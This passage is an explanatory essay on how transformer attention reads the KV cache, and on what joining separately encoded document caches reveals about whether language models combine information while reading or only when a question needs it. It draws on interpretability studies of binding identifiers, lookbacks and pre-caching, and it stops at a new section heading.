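# Does attention combine information only when it is read? What joining separately computed caches shows about language models

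## How attention reads a cache, and what joining separate caches changes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Most of today's models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. When it processes later tokens, it reads these stored vectors through an operation called attention.

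Engineers looking for speed found that they could run a model over several documents separately, join the stored vectors, and then ask a question about the whole set. The model can often answer, even though it processed each document without access to the others. This raises the question of whether a model that reads two documents together combines their contents as it reads or only when a question needs both.

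### One attention head

Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors. The query stands for what the token looks for, the key for what it can be matched on, and the value for what it passes on when matched. For the token at position $m$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, divides by the square root of the key length $d$, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

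$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp(q_m \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le m} \exp(q_m \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\, v_n$$

The fraction on the left is the softmax. Its weights are positive and add up to one, so the output $o_m$ is a weighted average of values. The restriction $n \le m$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large dot products would otherwise push the softmax into a range where training is very slow.

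In an example with invented numbers and $d = 4$, the three tokens are "Lima has trams", and the query of "trams" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | (2, 1, 0, 3) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| has | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| trams | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

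The output for "trams" is about (7.9, 2.1), which is mostly the value of "Lima". If we hide "Lima" from the head, the weights on the other two tokens rise to 0.27 and 0.73, and the output becomes (3.7, 6.3). Hiding a token removes its value and also shifts its weight to the remaining tokens, because the weights must still sum to 1.

### Layers, and why the cache is the only route

A layer runs many heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), adds their output to the token's vector, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The next layer takes the result as its input. After one layer, the vector for "trams" already contains some information from "Lima", and the second layer computes its keys and values from that vector. From the second layer on, the keys and values stored for a token can therefore also contain information about other tokens.

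Because no token attends to later ones, later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model can compute them once and keep them. The KV cache holds these keys and values for every layer and every token read so far, and the pass that fills it is called prefill. Prefill is slow on long inputs. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 34-billion-parameter Llama model on one A40 graphics processor takes three seconds to prefill four thousand tokens, before it produces the first word of its answer.

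The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between tokens. Attention takes only a key and a value from each earlier token, and these are stored in the cache. So while a model reads, earlier text can affect later text only through the cache. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) applies this to text that describes a change, such as two boxes swapping contents. The architecture allows the model either to store information about the outcome in the cache entries it writes while reading about the swap, or to compute the outcome when asked about it.

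### Encoding documents apart and joining them

The practical setting is usually retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents from a database and puts them before the user's question. The same documents recur, so running prefill on them each time is wasteful. The standard way to avoid this is prefix caching, which reuses a stored cache when the new prompt matches the old one exactly from its first token. This does not reduce accuracy, because later text cannot change a prefix's cache. But the match fails if a different document comes first. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a production service where exact prefix caching could serve only 8% of requests. Storing every possible ordering in advance is impractical. *APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) puts the storage at 22 petabytes for ten chunks of 256 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

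The alternative is to encode each document once, alone, and join the results on demand.

1. The model reads document A by itself, starting from position zero, and the system saves its keys and values at every layer. It then does the same for document B, with no text in front.
2. The system adjusts B's stored keys so that they match B's place in the new prompt.
3. It puts the caches in a row, usually behind a short instruction.
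4. The model reads the question. The question's tokens attend to everything in the row, at every layer, and the model writes its answer.

The third step produces a concatenated cache. The usual procedure is joint encoding, which engineers call full prefill. The model reads all the documents in one pass, and later documents attend to earlier ones.

The second step needs some explanation, because nothing in the attention formula above depends on word order. Many current models, among them Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 3, add order through rotary position embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, devised. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats a pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. A turn leaves the length of the arrow unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional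 Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and affects the match between a query and a key only through the distance between them. With $R_m$ for the rotation that belongs to position $m$:

$$(R_m q) \cdot (R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k)$$

Suppose one pair turns by 10 degrees per position and document A has 30 tokens. A key at position 2 of document B, encoded alone, has turned by 20 degrees. After joining, its token is at position 32 and the angle should be 320 degrees, so the system turns the key by another 300, a step called position correction. Shifting a key by $\Delta$ places takes one multiplication, $k_{i+\Delta} = R_\Delta k_i$, which *KV Packet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as negligible next to a pass through the model. A question token at position 40 is then matched with that key at the correct distance of 8 places. Without the correction, the distance would be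 38.

Values are not rotated, so they need no correction. *KVLink* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gets the same result by storing the keys unrotated and rotating them only once their final position is known. Attention within a document was already correct, because the distances between its own tokens are the same wherever the document is placed. *TurboRAG* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on this. Some systems deliberately skip the correction. In *APE*, the documents share one range of positions so that each is equally close to the question.

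### What joining removes

Position correction only sets the keys to the correct angles. It cannot supply the information that document B's tokens would have drawn from document A, because the model computed B's cache without A in context. Concatenating separate caches therefore removes cross-document attention, meaning all attention from tokens of one document to tokens of an earlier one, at every layer. In Shi and colleagues' set-up, it also removes the documents' attention to the instruction at the start of the prompt, which is a smaller loss.

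All other attention connections remain. Each token still attends to all the earlier tokens in its own document. The question and each word of the answer still attend to every token of every document at every layer. The model can therefore combine a fact from A with a fact from B while processing the question, using all its layers. But B's tokens have not already combined the two facts, so the question cannot read that result from them.

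Ten documents of a hundred tokens each give 500,500 token pairs under joint encoding and 50,500 in a concatenated cache, so about nine-tenths of the pairs are lost. Most of the lost pairs may carry little information. Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights for a prompt with four chunks of text and found that each chunk attended mainly to itself, with sparse attention between chunks. But that is only one prompt, and a few strong connections between chunks could matter more than thousands of weak ones.

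Yao and colleagues give an example of what joining separate caches might lose. One text gives Lionel Messi's career statistics, another gives Cristiano Ronaldo's, and the question is how many more World Cup goals Messi has scored. When the texts are encoded together, the tokens of the second can attend to Messi's total, and the model answers correctly. When the caches are computed separately and concatenated, the question's tokens are the first that can attend to both totals, and the model rambles without giving the correct answer. The authors chose this example to support their argument, and the accuracy lost by joining caches varies considerably with the task and the model.

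The two caches can differ only from the second layer on. The first layer computes keys and values from each token's own embedding, before any attention takes place, so these are the same under either procedure once positions are corrected.

### Several first tokens instead of one

Concatenation also adds attention sinks. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models put a surprising share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax, which makes the weights add up to one even when nothing in the text matches the query well. The surplus goes to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them.

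They ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over a long book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks across autoregressive models, including small ones, and describes them as a place to hold surplus attention that may contribute nothing to the output. Sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters trained with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one, which fits this explanation.

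When a document is encoded alone, its first token becomes a sink. Joining the caches of four such documents gives four sinks, where joint encoding would have produced one, at the very start. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CacheClip* that this pattern differs from what the model met in training. The effect on the attention weights can be large. Suppose a sink's exponential is 20 and the exponentials of all the useful tokens sum to 5 (invented numbers again). The useful tokens then get 20% of the attention with one sink, but only about 6% with four equal sinks.

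The sinks may also help explain why separate caches fit together at all. In *APE*, Yang and colleagues compared the keys of first tokens from unrelated texts and found that they point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Later keys in each text lie at similar angles to that shared direction, so a query can compare keys from documents that the model never read together. When the researchers rotated the first tokens' keys around a different random axis for each document, accuracy from the joined cache began to fail at 90 degrees. When they used the same axis for all documents, accuracy held until about 150 degrees. To deal with the surplus sinks, they put the same short prefix in front of every document before encoding it and keep only one copy of the prefix when joining the caches.

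### From Prompt Cache to two readings

Gim, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the early system that reused text in this way, *Prompt Cache*, and presented it at the MLSys conference in 2024. A user marks the reusable pieces of a prompt as "prompt modules" in a schema, and the system encodes each module alone. The schema fixes every module's position in advance, so the system does not rotate stored keys afterwards. For example, a module listed after two others of 50 and 60 tokens starts at position 110. A prompt that leaves out a module has a gap in its numbering, but the models still worked with such gaps. Because the system encodes each module alone, Gim and colleagues advised users to make each one self-contained. For modules that depend on one another, they offered "scaffolds", groups that the system encodes together, which takes extra memory.

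Many such systems have appeared since. *DARIC* (2026) calls the approach position-independent reuse, to distinguish it from prefix caching, and divides related systems into those that retrain the model to read separate caches and those that recompute selected tokens after joining. These systems were built to produce faster answers, but joining separate caches removes one kind of attention and keeps the rest, so it also serves as an experiment on what the removed kind does. The results can be interpreted in two ways.

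Late binding is the claim that a model combines information only when a later token, such as one in the question, reads the cache. On this view, each token's cache entry mostly holds that token's own content, so the question's tokens can read much the same information from a document whether the model encoded it alone or after others.

The rival claim is that models combine information across tokens and documents before they read the question that requires it. On this view, part of what joint encoding stores for a later document is computed from the earlier ones, and a concatenated cache lacks that part.

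## The case that binding happens when the question is read

A model that reads documents before the question cannot determine which of their facts will matter. Ten documents with ten facts each contain 4,500 pairs of facts from different documents, and answering the question may require any of those pairs or none. A token's keys and values have a fixed length and could hardly hold the results of combining every pair. Storing each fact where later tokens can find it, and combining facts when a question requires it, would be more efficient.

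Research on the internal workings of language models gives this idea a good deal of support. Wu and Shomali summarize earlier work on how models track people and objects in a text as mostly finding that models work out what belongs with what when the question arrives. "Late binding" is an interpretation of that research. The researchers write of lookbacks, lazy evaluation or non-incremental tracking, and some use the word "binding" for an earlier step.

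### Three claims under one name

Late binding can mean three different things. From the strongest to the weakest, they are:

- The token claim: each token's cache entry holds only that token's own content.
- The document claim: the cache entries of a document hold only content from that document, though its tokens may have exchanged information among themselves.
- The answer claim: whatever the cache holds, the model puts the final answer together only once it reads the question.

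The token claim implies the document claim, which implies the answer claim for any question that needs more than one document. The reverse implications do not hold. In the example with Messi's and Ronaldo's World Cup goals, a model might record in the cache of the second text that Messi scored more, which would make the document claim false, and still subtract only when the question asks for the difference.

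A successful concatenation cannot support the token claim, because document B's tokens may have combined as much of B's own content as they would have if the documents had been encoded together.

A correct answer is evidence about the document claim and the answer claim only if the question needs more than one document. In a concatenated cache, the document claim is true by construction. A correct answer then shows that the model can combine the two facts while it processes the question, without information about A in B's cache. Under joint encoding, the same model might still work differently and use information about A from B's entries when they contain it. To find out, researchers have to examine the internals of a model that has read the whole text in one pass.

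### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. The model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt found that it adds a matching label, a binding identifier, to the vectors of each name and its country. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair, the stored vectors are roughly

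$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ stands for the content and $b$ for the identifier. The identifier depends on the pair's number and is the same whoever the people are. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose identifier goes with Bob's.

Several experiments on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model support this account. In one, the researchers ran the model on two texts, copied the vectors of a country from one run into the other, and kept the vectors of all other tokens fixed. The model then answered as if the copied country had been in the original text. Joining caches also relies on vectors from one context working in another. But in this experiment, the copied country always came from the same place in its pair list as the country it replaced, so its vectors already had the right identifier.

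They also changed the rotary angles, much as position correction does, so that the two names seemed to have traded places. This hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favours whichever country seems to come later. So the model does not use position to determine which words belong together.

In the most telling test, the researchers swapped only the identifiers. They estimated the difference between the two identifiers from 500 samples, then added it to one vector and subtracted it from the other. The table gives the accuracy of the answers, measured against the original text.

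| Change to the stored vectors | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. If the model had stored "Bob lives in Bangkok" as a finished fact, swapping two labels should not have changed its answer. Identifiers from other tasks also worked. In a version with three pairs, identifiers from a task about people's favourite fruits gave an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

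These results contradict the token claim, because the entry for "Thailand" contains a label that comes from its context. Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a token stores another token's content directly. They gave Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a list of lettered options ("C: Negative", "A: Positive") and then a film review to classify. They then replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a text in which the letters were swapped. The words at those positions were the same in both texts, yet the model's answers almost completely switched to the other letters. The vectors at the end of each option therefore contained its letter before the model processed the review.

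### A lookback, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole path from story to answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model might be asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

As the model reads the story, it marks Carla as the second character and the cup as the second object. It copies these marks, called the source reference, to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address. That token also holds a payload, the mark "second drink". When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as the pointer. The pointer shapes the last token's query and the address shapes the key of "coffee". The query and key therefore match,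 and attention copies the payload to the last token.

The last token now holds "second drink", which is still only a reference, so the model attends to the earlier tokens again. This time "second drink" is the pointer, the same mark at "coffee" is the address, and the payload is the word "coffee".

| What the model stores | At which token | Role | Layers | Needs the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
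| "second character", "second object" | "Carla", "cup" | source reference | 20–34 | no |
| copies of both marks | "coffee" | address | 33–38 | no |
| "second drink" | "coffee" | payload | 33–38 | no |
| copies of both marks | last token | pointer | by 34 | yes |
| "second drink" | last token | first payload, next pointer | 34–52 | yes |
| "coffee" | last token | answer | from 56 | yes |

The layer numbers give depth in the network. The first three rows would look the same if the question never came.

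One experiment shows the difference between a reference to the answer and the answer itself. The researchers wrote a second story that mentions Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea. They then copied the last token's vector from that run into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector carried the mark "first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story. So even after the model has processed the question through more than half its layers, the last token still holds a reference to the answer.

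Other sentences in a story can work the same way. When a story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model writes a mark at that sentence, and the question tokens attend back to it to retrieve what Bob knows. At layers 24 to 31, replacing only the sentence's vectors had no effect, and neither did replacing only those of the question and answer tokens. Replacing both together did have an effect, as expected if a pointer has to match an address.

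The researchers suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model can't access later text, so it does better to place addresses beside information that may be useful than to resolve every possible question in advance. The evidence comes from experiments on 80 pairs of very simple stories at a time, but the researchers report similar results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

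In longer texts, numbering alone does not explain the answers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on lists of twenty groups such as "Ann loves pie". The model relied on a group's position at the start and end of the list, but in the middle position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour, and the model relied more on two other routes. One finds "pie" because the token "pie" carries information about "Ann", and the other uses a direct pointer to the word "pie". A formula that mixes all three routes matched the model's predictions with 95% agreement. The two additional routes put even more of the surrounding sentence into each token's entry, which counts further against the token claim, but the model still picks out the answer when it reads the question.

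### The question supplies the criterion

If binding happens when the question is read, the query should contain the criterion for the answer, and the stored keys should hold only what each item is. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found this arrangement in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it a list of items and then a question, such as which item is a fruit. Fewer than 2% of the model's heads carry "is this a fruit?" in the query of the last token. When the researchers copied that query into a run with a different list and a question about vehicles, the model picked the fruit in 86% of cases. When they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model picked the unrelated item in 78% of cases. Disabling these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of random heads left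 it at 99.6%.

When the question came before the list, copying the query had almost no effect. The model had already checked each item against the criterion as it read the list, and had stored the result with the item. When the researchers planted this stored result on an item that fitted neither question, the model chose that item. The same model therefore combines information early if it already knows the criterion, and late otherwise. Retrieval systems usually place documents before the question, so this supports late binding in that setting. Late combination results from the order of the text, and attention itself does not require it. The filter heads also do not explain every task, since the model could still count matching items with 90% accuracy when they were disabled.

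*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) directly tests the match between query and key in Gemma-9B. It reports that shifting the binding identifier in the query moved attention to a different object and changed the answer in 47% of cases. Shifting the identifiers in the keys also redirected attention. Shifting query and keys together cancelled the effect on attention, and the answer changed in only 12% of cases, close to the result for random directions. In *Attention as Binding*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Dhayalkar (2026) proposes a similar account of attention in general, with keys as roles and values as whatever fills them.

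Some of the clearest support for the answer claim comes from arithmetic. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs for sums such as 42 + 20 + 15. For almost half the layers, they replaced each token's vector with an average over many sums, so that it held no information about the other numbers. Then they let the last token attend to the others for only two layers and made it finish alone. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it could normally solve. It therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and the third one later. The restricted model did worse on other problems, solving 71% of the multiplications and 31% of the problems of the form A − B + C that it could normally solve.

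None of this involves separate documents. The nearest evidence comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), which tests texts where one unit refers to another that holds the answer. The question shares no rare word with the answer's unit and leads to it only through the referring unit. The model read the answer in full when both units lay inside its near window, but read nothing when they lay outside it, even if it had originally encoded the document with full attention. Full attention would have let the referring unit's tokens take up the answer as the model encoded them, but their keys and values contained none of it. In a related test, when a unit became visible only after the model had processed the relevant words, the model did not read it while other units competed with it. After encoding the question again, the model read the unit every time.

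This directly supports the document claim under joint encoding. But the tests require the model to find and copy a planted item, and preparing anything in advance would help little with that task.

### Objects in boxes

A model should have more reason to compute ahead when a text describes changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe up to twelve operations, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. Suppose the peach starts in Box 1, and someone puts a watch there and then moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple.

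If the model updated a representation of the world as it read, its internal vectors would encode the contents of all seven boxes by the end. To test this, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given fact from those vectors. They applied the probes to the last token, "the". One set predicted where each of 100 possible objects was. For objects mentioned in the text, its accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer of CodeLlama-13B, with chance at about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and its accuracy came near 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

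The last token does not need the contents of the other six boxes, however, so despite a low score there, the model could still track them at earlier tokens. The researchers therefore also probed the box number in each operation for that box's contents at that point. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the last token, the figures were 63% and 57%. This makes it less likely that the model keeps a running record, but the researchers trained these probes only on the last layer. Prakash and colleagues found addresses and payloads in the middle layers, where a running record might also be. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent, since Wu and Shomali trained a reader that extracted information from such cache entries even though the model itself rarely uses that information.

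The model could also have worked through the changes in order, layer by layer, after reading the question. In that case, probes for the original contents of Box 1 (the peach) should do best in early layers, probes for the contents after the first change in later ones, and so on. Tang and colleagues instead found that probes for earlier contents did best at about the same layers as probes for the final contents, but with lower accuracy. One would expect this if the model gathers all relevant operations in parallel, because successive states of a box share most of their objects.

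Neither model was good at the task in this format. CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents in fewer than 30% of cases, even without counting empty boxes, and Llama-3.1-70B in 26% to 56%, depending on the number of changes. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reached 57% to 91%, but the probes did not cover that setting. The test across layers used only texts the model answered correctly. Still, a model that tracks objects more reliably may use another method.

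### The REMOVE tag

Removing an object is the hardest of the three operations to explain, because the model has to leave out a word it has read. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the object with a tag that makes the word less likely in the answer. They located the tag with probes, erased it at one layer, and let the model answer again. When they erased the tag at "jar" in the phrase "Remove the jar from Box 2", in the early layers, the model named the jar as if nobody had removed it. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect, even though probes could detect it there.

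So the model uses the object's tag, whichever box the phrase names. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on certain kinds of text, and wrote 300 of each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| The text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| removes a hat from a box that never held it | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| removes a pill from one of two boxes that each hold a pill | 0.56 | 0.27 |
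| removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Erasing the tag fixed 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two kinds of text. A model that updated the contents of each box as it read should not make these mistakes. The larger model makes fewer of them, and almost none when the object is put back, so it must have an additional way of tracking the order of events.

### What the model writes before the question

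A question can only match an identifier, address or tag that is already in the cache, so the model must have written it earlier. One could object that writing it is itself advance computation. Feng and Steinhardt call this writing step "binding", so in their vocabulary binding happens while the model reads the text, and only the lookup happens when it reads the question.

How serious the objection is depends on where these tags come from. The REMOVE tag is at the object's token in the phrase that orders the removal. When the model processes "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", it has already read "Remove", so it needs only the words just before to write the tag. The tags also do not build up from one phrase to the next. When Tang and colleagues probed a later phrase for the accumulated record of where each object was and which had been removed, the probes did little better than chance.

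The address at "coffee" likewise records who and what belongs to that drink, using information from the same sentence. The steps are divided the same way when an object is put into a box. One group of attention heads links the object to the box number inside the phrase, and three other groups operate at the words of the question.

A defender of late binding can therefore concede that tokens store information about their neighbours before the question is read, without weakening the case much. Most of this information is already stated in the sentence, and is stored in a form that a later query can match. The model has not yet worked out the contents of Box 1 or subtracted one total from another. Encoding separate documents independently should preserve the stored information, because the words that produce each piece of it are in the same document.

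The ordering marks are an exception. Carla is the "second character" only because the story has already mentioned Bob. If Bob's sentence were in one document and Carla's in another, joint encoding could mark her as second, while separate encoding would mark each of them as first. Strictly speaking, this contradicts the document claim, even though only a number crosses the boundary between the documents.

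Joining the caches could also cause confusion if the pairs in each document are numbered from one, because pairs from different documents would then share a number. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs in one text the same identifier, accuracy fell to chance. The other mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe might avoid this confusion, because a token that carries information about "Carla" differs from one that carries information about "Bob" even when their numbers match.

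## The case that documents are combined before the question arrives

Under late binding, all the combining happens at the tokens of the question and the answer. These tokens are few, and each goes through the layers only once. The documents before them may contain thousands of tokens, and the model runs each of those through all its layers too, regardless of what it computes there. If it did part of the combining at the document tokens, it would use no more compute and would have less left to do at the question's tokens.

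The model could prepare just the few results that questions often require, such as which of two totals is larger. Whether models do this depends first on whether training encourages it.

### Why training rewards preparation

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training texts. A loss measures how improbable the model considered the token that actually came next, and training changes the parameters to lower it, following a gradient that gives the direction of the change. One might expect a token's vector to end up with only what helps to predict the next token. But later tokens read its keys and values, so their losses depend on it as well. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the gradient in a form that separates the two influences. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on the prediction at position $i$, $\theta_i$ for the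 parameters as the model uses them at that position, and $T$ for the length of the text:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big]$$

The first term improves the prediction at position $i$, and the second improves what position $i$ stores for later positions. Suppose a text gives the goal totals of two players and says a page later that one scored more. The gradient from the loss on that later statement flows back through attention to the keys and values of the earlier tokens, so training favors storing the comparison there before it is needed.

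To test whether the two jobs interfere with each other, Monea and colleagues inserted an extra token after every token of the text. The model made its predictions at the extra tokens and discarded their keys and values after 64 places, so the long-term cache held only the entries of the original tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 across five model sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Much of the gain came from the extra computation, since a control that had the same extra step but didn't separate the jobs lowered the loss by 0.048 at the largest size, compared with 0.068 with separation. Separating the jobs accounts for about 0.02 at every size, so they do interfere, but only slightly.

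In these experiments, a mask stopped the models from attending to other documents during training, so losses on later tokens could reward them for combining sentences only within a document. A retrieval system puts its passages into one prompt without such a mask. A model that learned to combine sentences within a document might also combine separate passages, but the experiments did not test this.

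### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguished two ways useful information can get into the cache. In pre-caching, the model computes something at a token because later tokens will need it, even though it does not help with the prediction there. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and the same features happen to help later.

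Preparing for a later word can be hard to separate from predicting the next one, as an example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) shows. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model already represents "accountant" at this point, and disabling that representation makes "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning, but the representation is also useful immediately, because it helps the model choose the article.

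Wu and colleagues separated the two by blocking gradients, which removed the second term of the formula above. Training then no longer adjusted the computation at one token to help predictions at later tokens, though the model could still read its cache. They called this training myopic and used the rise in loss to measure pre-caching.

They first tried this on an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and the result of a coin toss $z_n$, which is 1 or 0, and has to output

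$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the toss gives 0, the model only has to repeat the current number, but when it gives 1, the model needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. The easy way to get this sum is to compute each sine when its number arrives and let later positions add them up. A model that waits until the sum is needed has to compute ten sines at once. When every toss gave 1, two-layer models reached a loss of 0.007 with ordinary training and 1.26 with blocked gradients, which is no better than always answering zero. Probes on the normally trained models found the sine of each number after the first layer at that number's own position, where it was of no use.

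In another version, the coin gave 1 only once in a hundred tosses. About 90% of the sines never entered any sum, yet the model still learned to compute them. Its loss, scaled for how rarely the sums occurred, was 0.10, compared with 1.10 when gradients were blocked. A model may therefore compute results in advance that it will probably never use, if they take little computation. This weakens the argument that computing in advance would be too wasteful. But each sine depends on only one number, so the model did not combine any two numbers in advance.

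On ordinary text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design and got a loss of 3.28 normally, 3.40 with blocked gradients, and 5.33 when tokens could not read earlier ones at all. Access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05, and blocking the gradients removed only about 6% of that benefit, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of it in this small model. When the researchers continued training Pythia models, the effect of blocking gradients grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward, and they judged it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. Even that model is tiny by today's standards. All the texts were also just 64 tokens long, so the models had hardly any chance to gain from combining separate passages.

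### Features that do not help with the next token

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger increase in loss from blocking gradients. On simple children's stories, small models had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with blocked gradients. Part of the difference from the GPT-2 result may come from the method. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the matrices that produce keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after the keys and values are computed. Blocking hardly affected grammatical features such as parts of speech, but pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was.

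In the same study, Rofin and colleagues describe a third way a feature can arise, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position also appears at positions where it has no use. A token can therefore hold information for later tokens even though no later loss trained the model to store it there.

But some circuits cannot develop without pre-caching. In one task, the first half of a text consisted of random tokens, and the second half repeated whichever token had most often followed "A" in the first. To solve this, a model has to mark every token that directly follows an "A". The mark is useless while the text is still random, and models with blocked gradients never learned the task.

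The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced have a similar structure. The address at "coffee" does little to help predict the full stop after it, and is useful only when a question about the cup arrives. Late binding may therefore need pre-caching as much as the rival view does, so evidence that a model stores information for later does not decide between them. To support the rival view, the evidence must show that the stored information is itself a combination.

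A model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello comes closer to that. Probes can recover the state of the board from its vectors, and a square's state depends on many earlier moves. Rofin and colleagues found that probes recovered squares with no bearing on the next legal moves less accurately than other squares, but still better than chance. For these squares, the immediate prediction had no detectable influence during training. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence, and the estimate for circuit sharing was higher. So the model combines moves before it needs the result, perhaps mostly as a by-product of tracking squares that matter at other moments. Combining early is also more useful in Othello than in most texts, because almost every move depends on the board. In the stories about boxes that Tang and colleagues used, there is only one question, which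 comes at the end and concerns a single box.

Researchers often cite another finding as a sign of preparation: a probe can partly predict the next several tokens from a single vector. Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains this in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They removed one feature at a time and counted it as pre-cached if its removal mainly affected later predictions rather than the immediate one. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. Pre-cached features contributed less than direct ones at every distance. This look-ahead therefore seems to come from breadcrumbs, features that serve the immediate prediction and also happen to help later ones, so it is poor evidence of preparation. Pre-cached features may still be important at longer range, since a question can come hundreds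 of tokens after the passage it concerns. The features with the strongest tilt toward later predictions often had to do with program code, where a bracket or a definition may matter much further on.

### What the second passage could gain from the first

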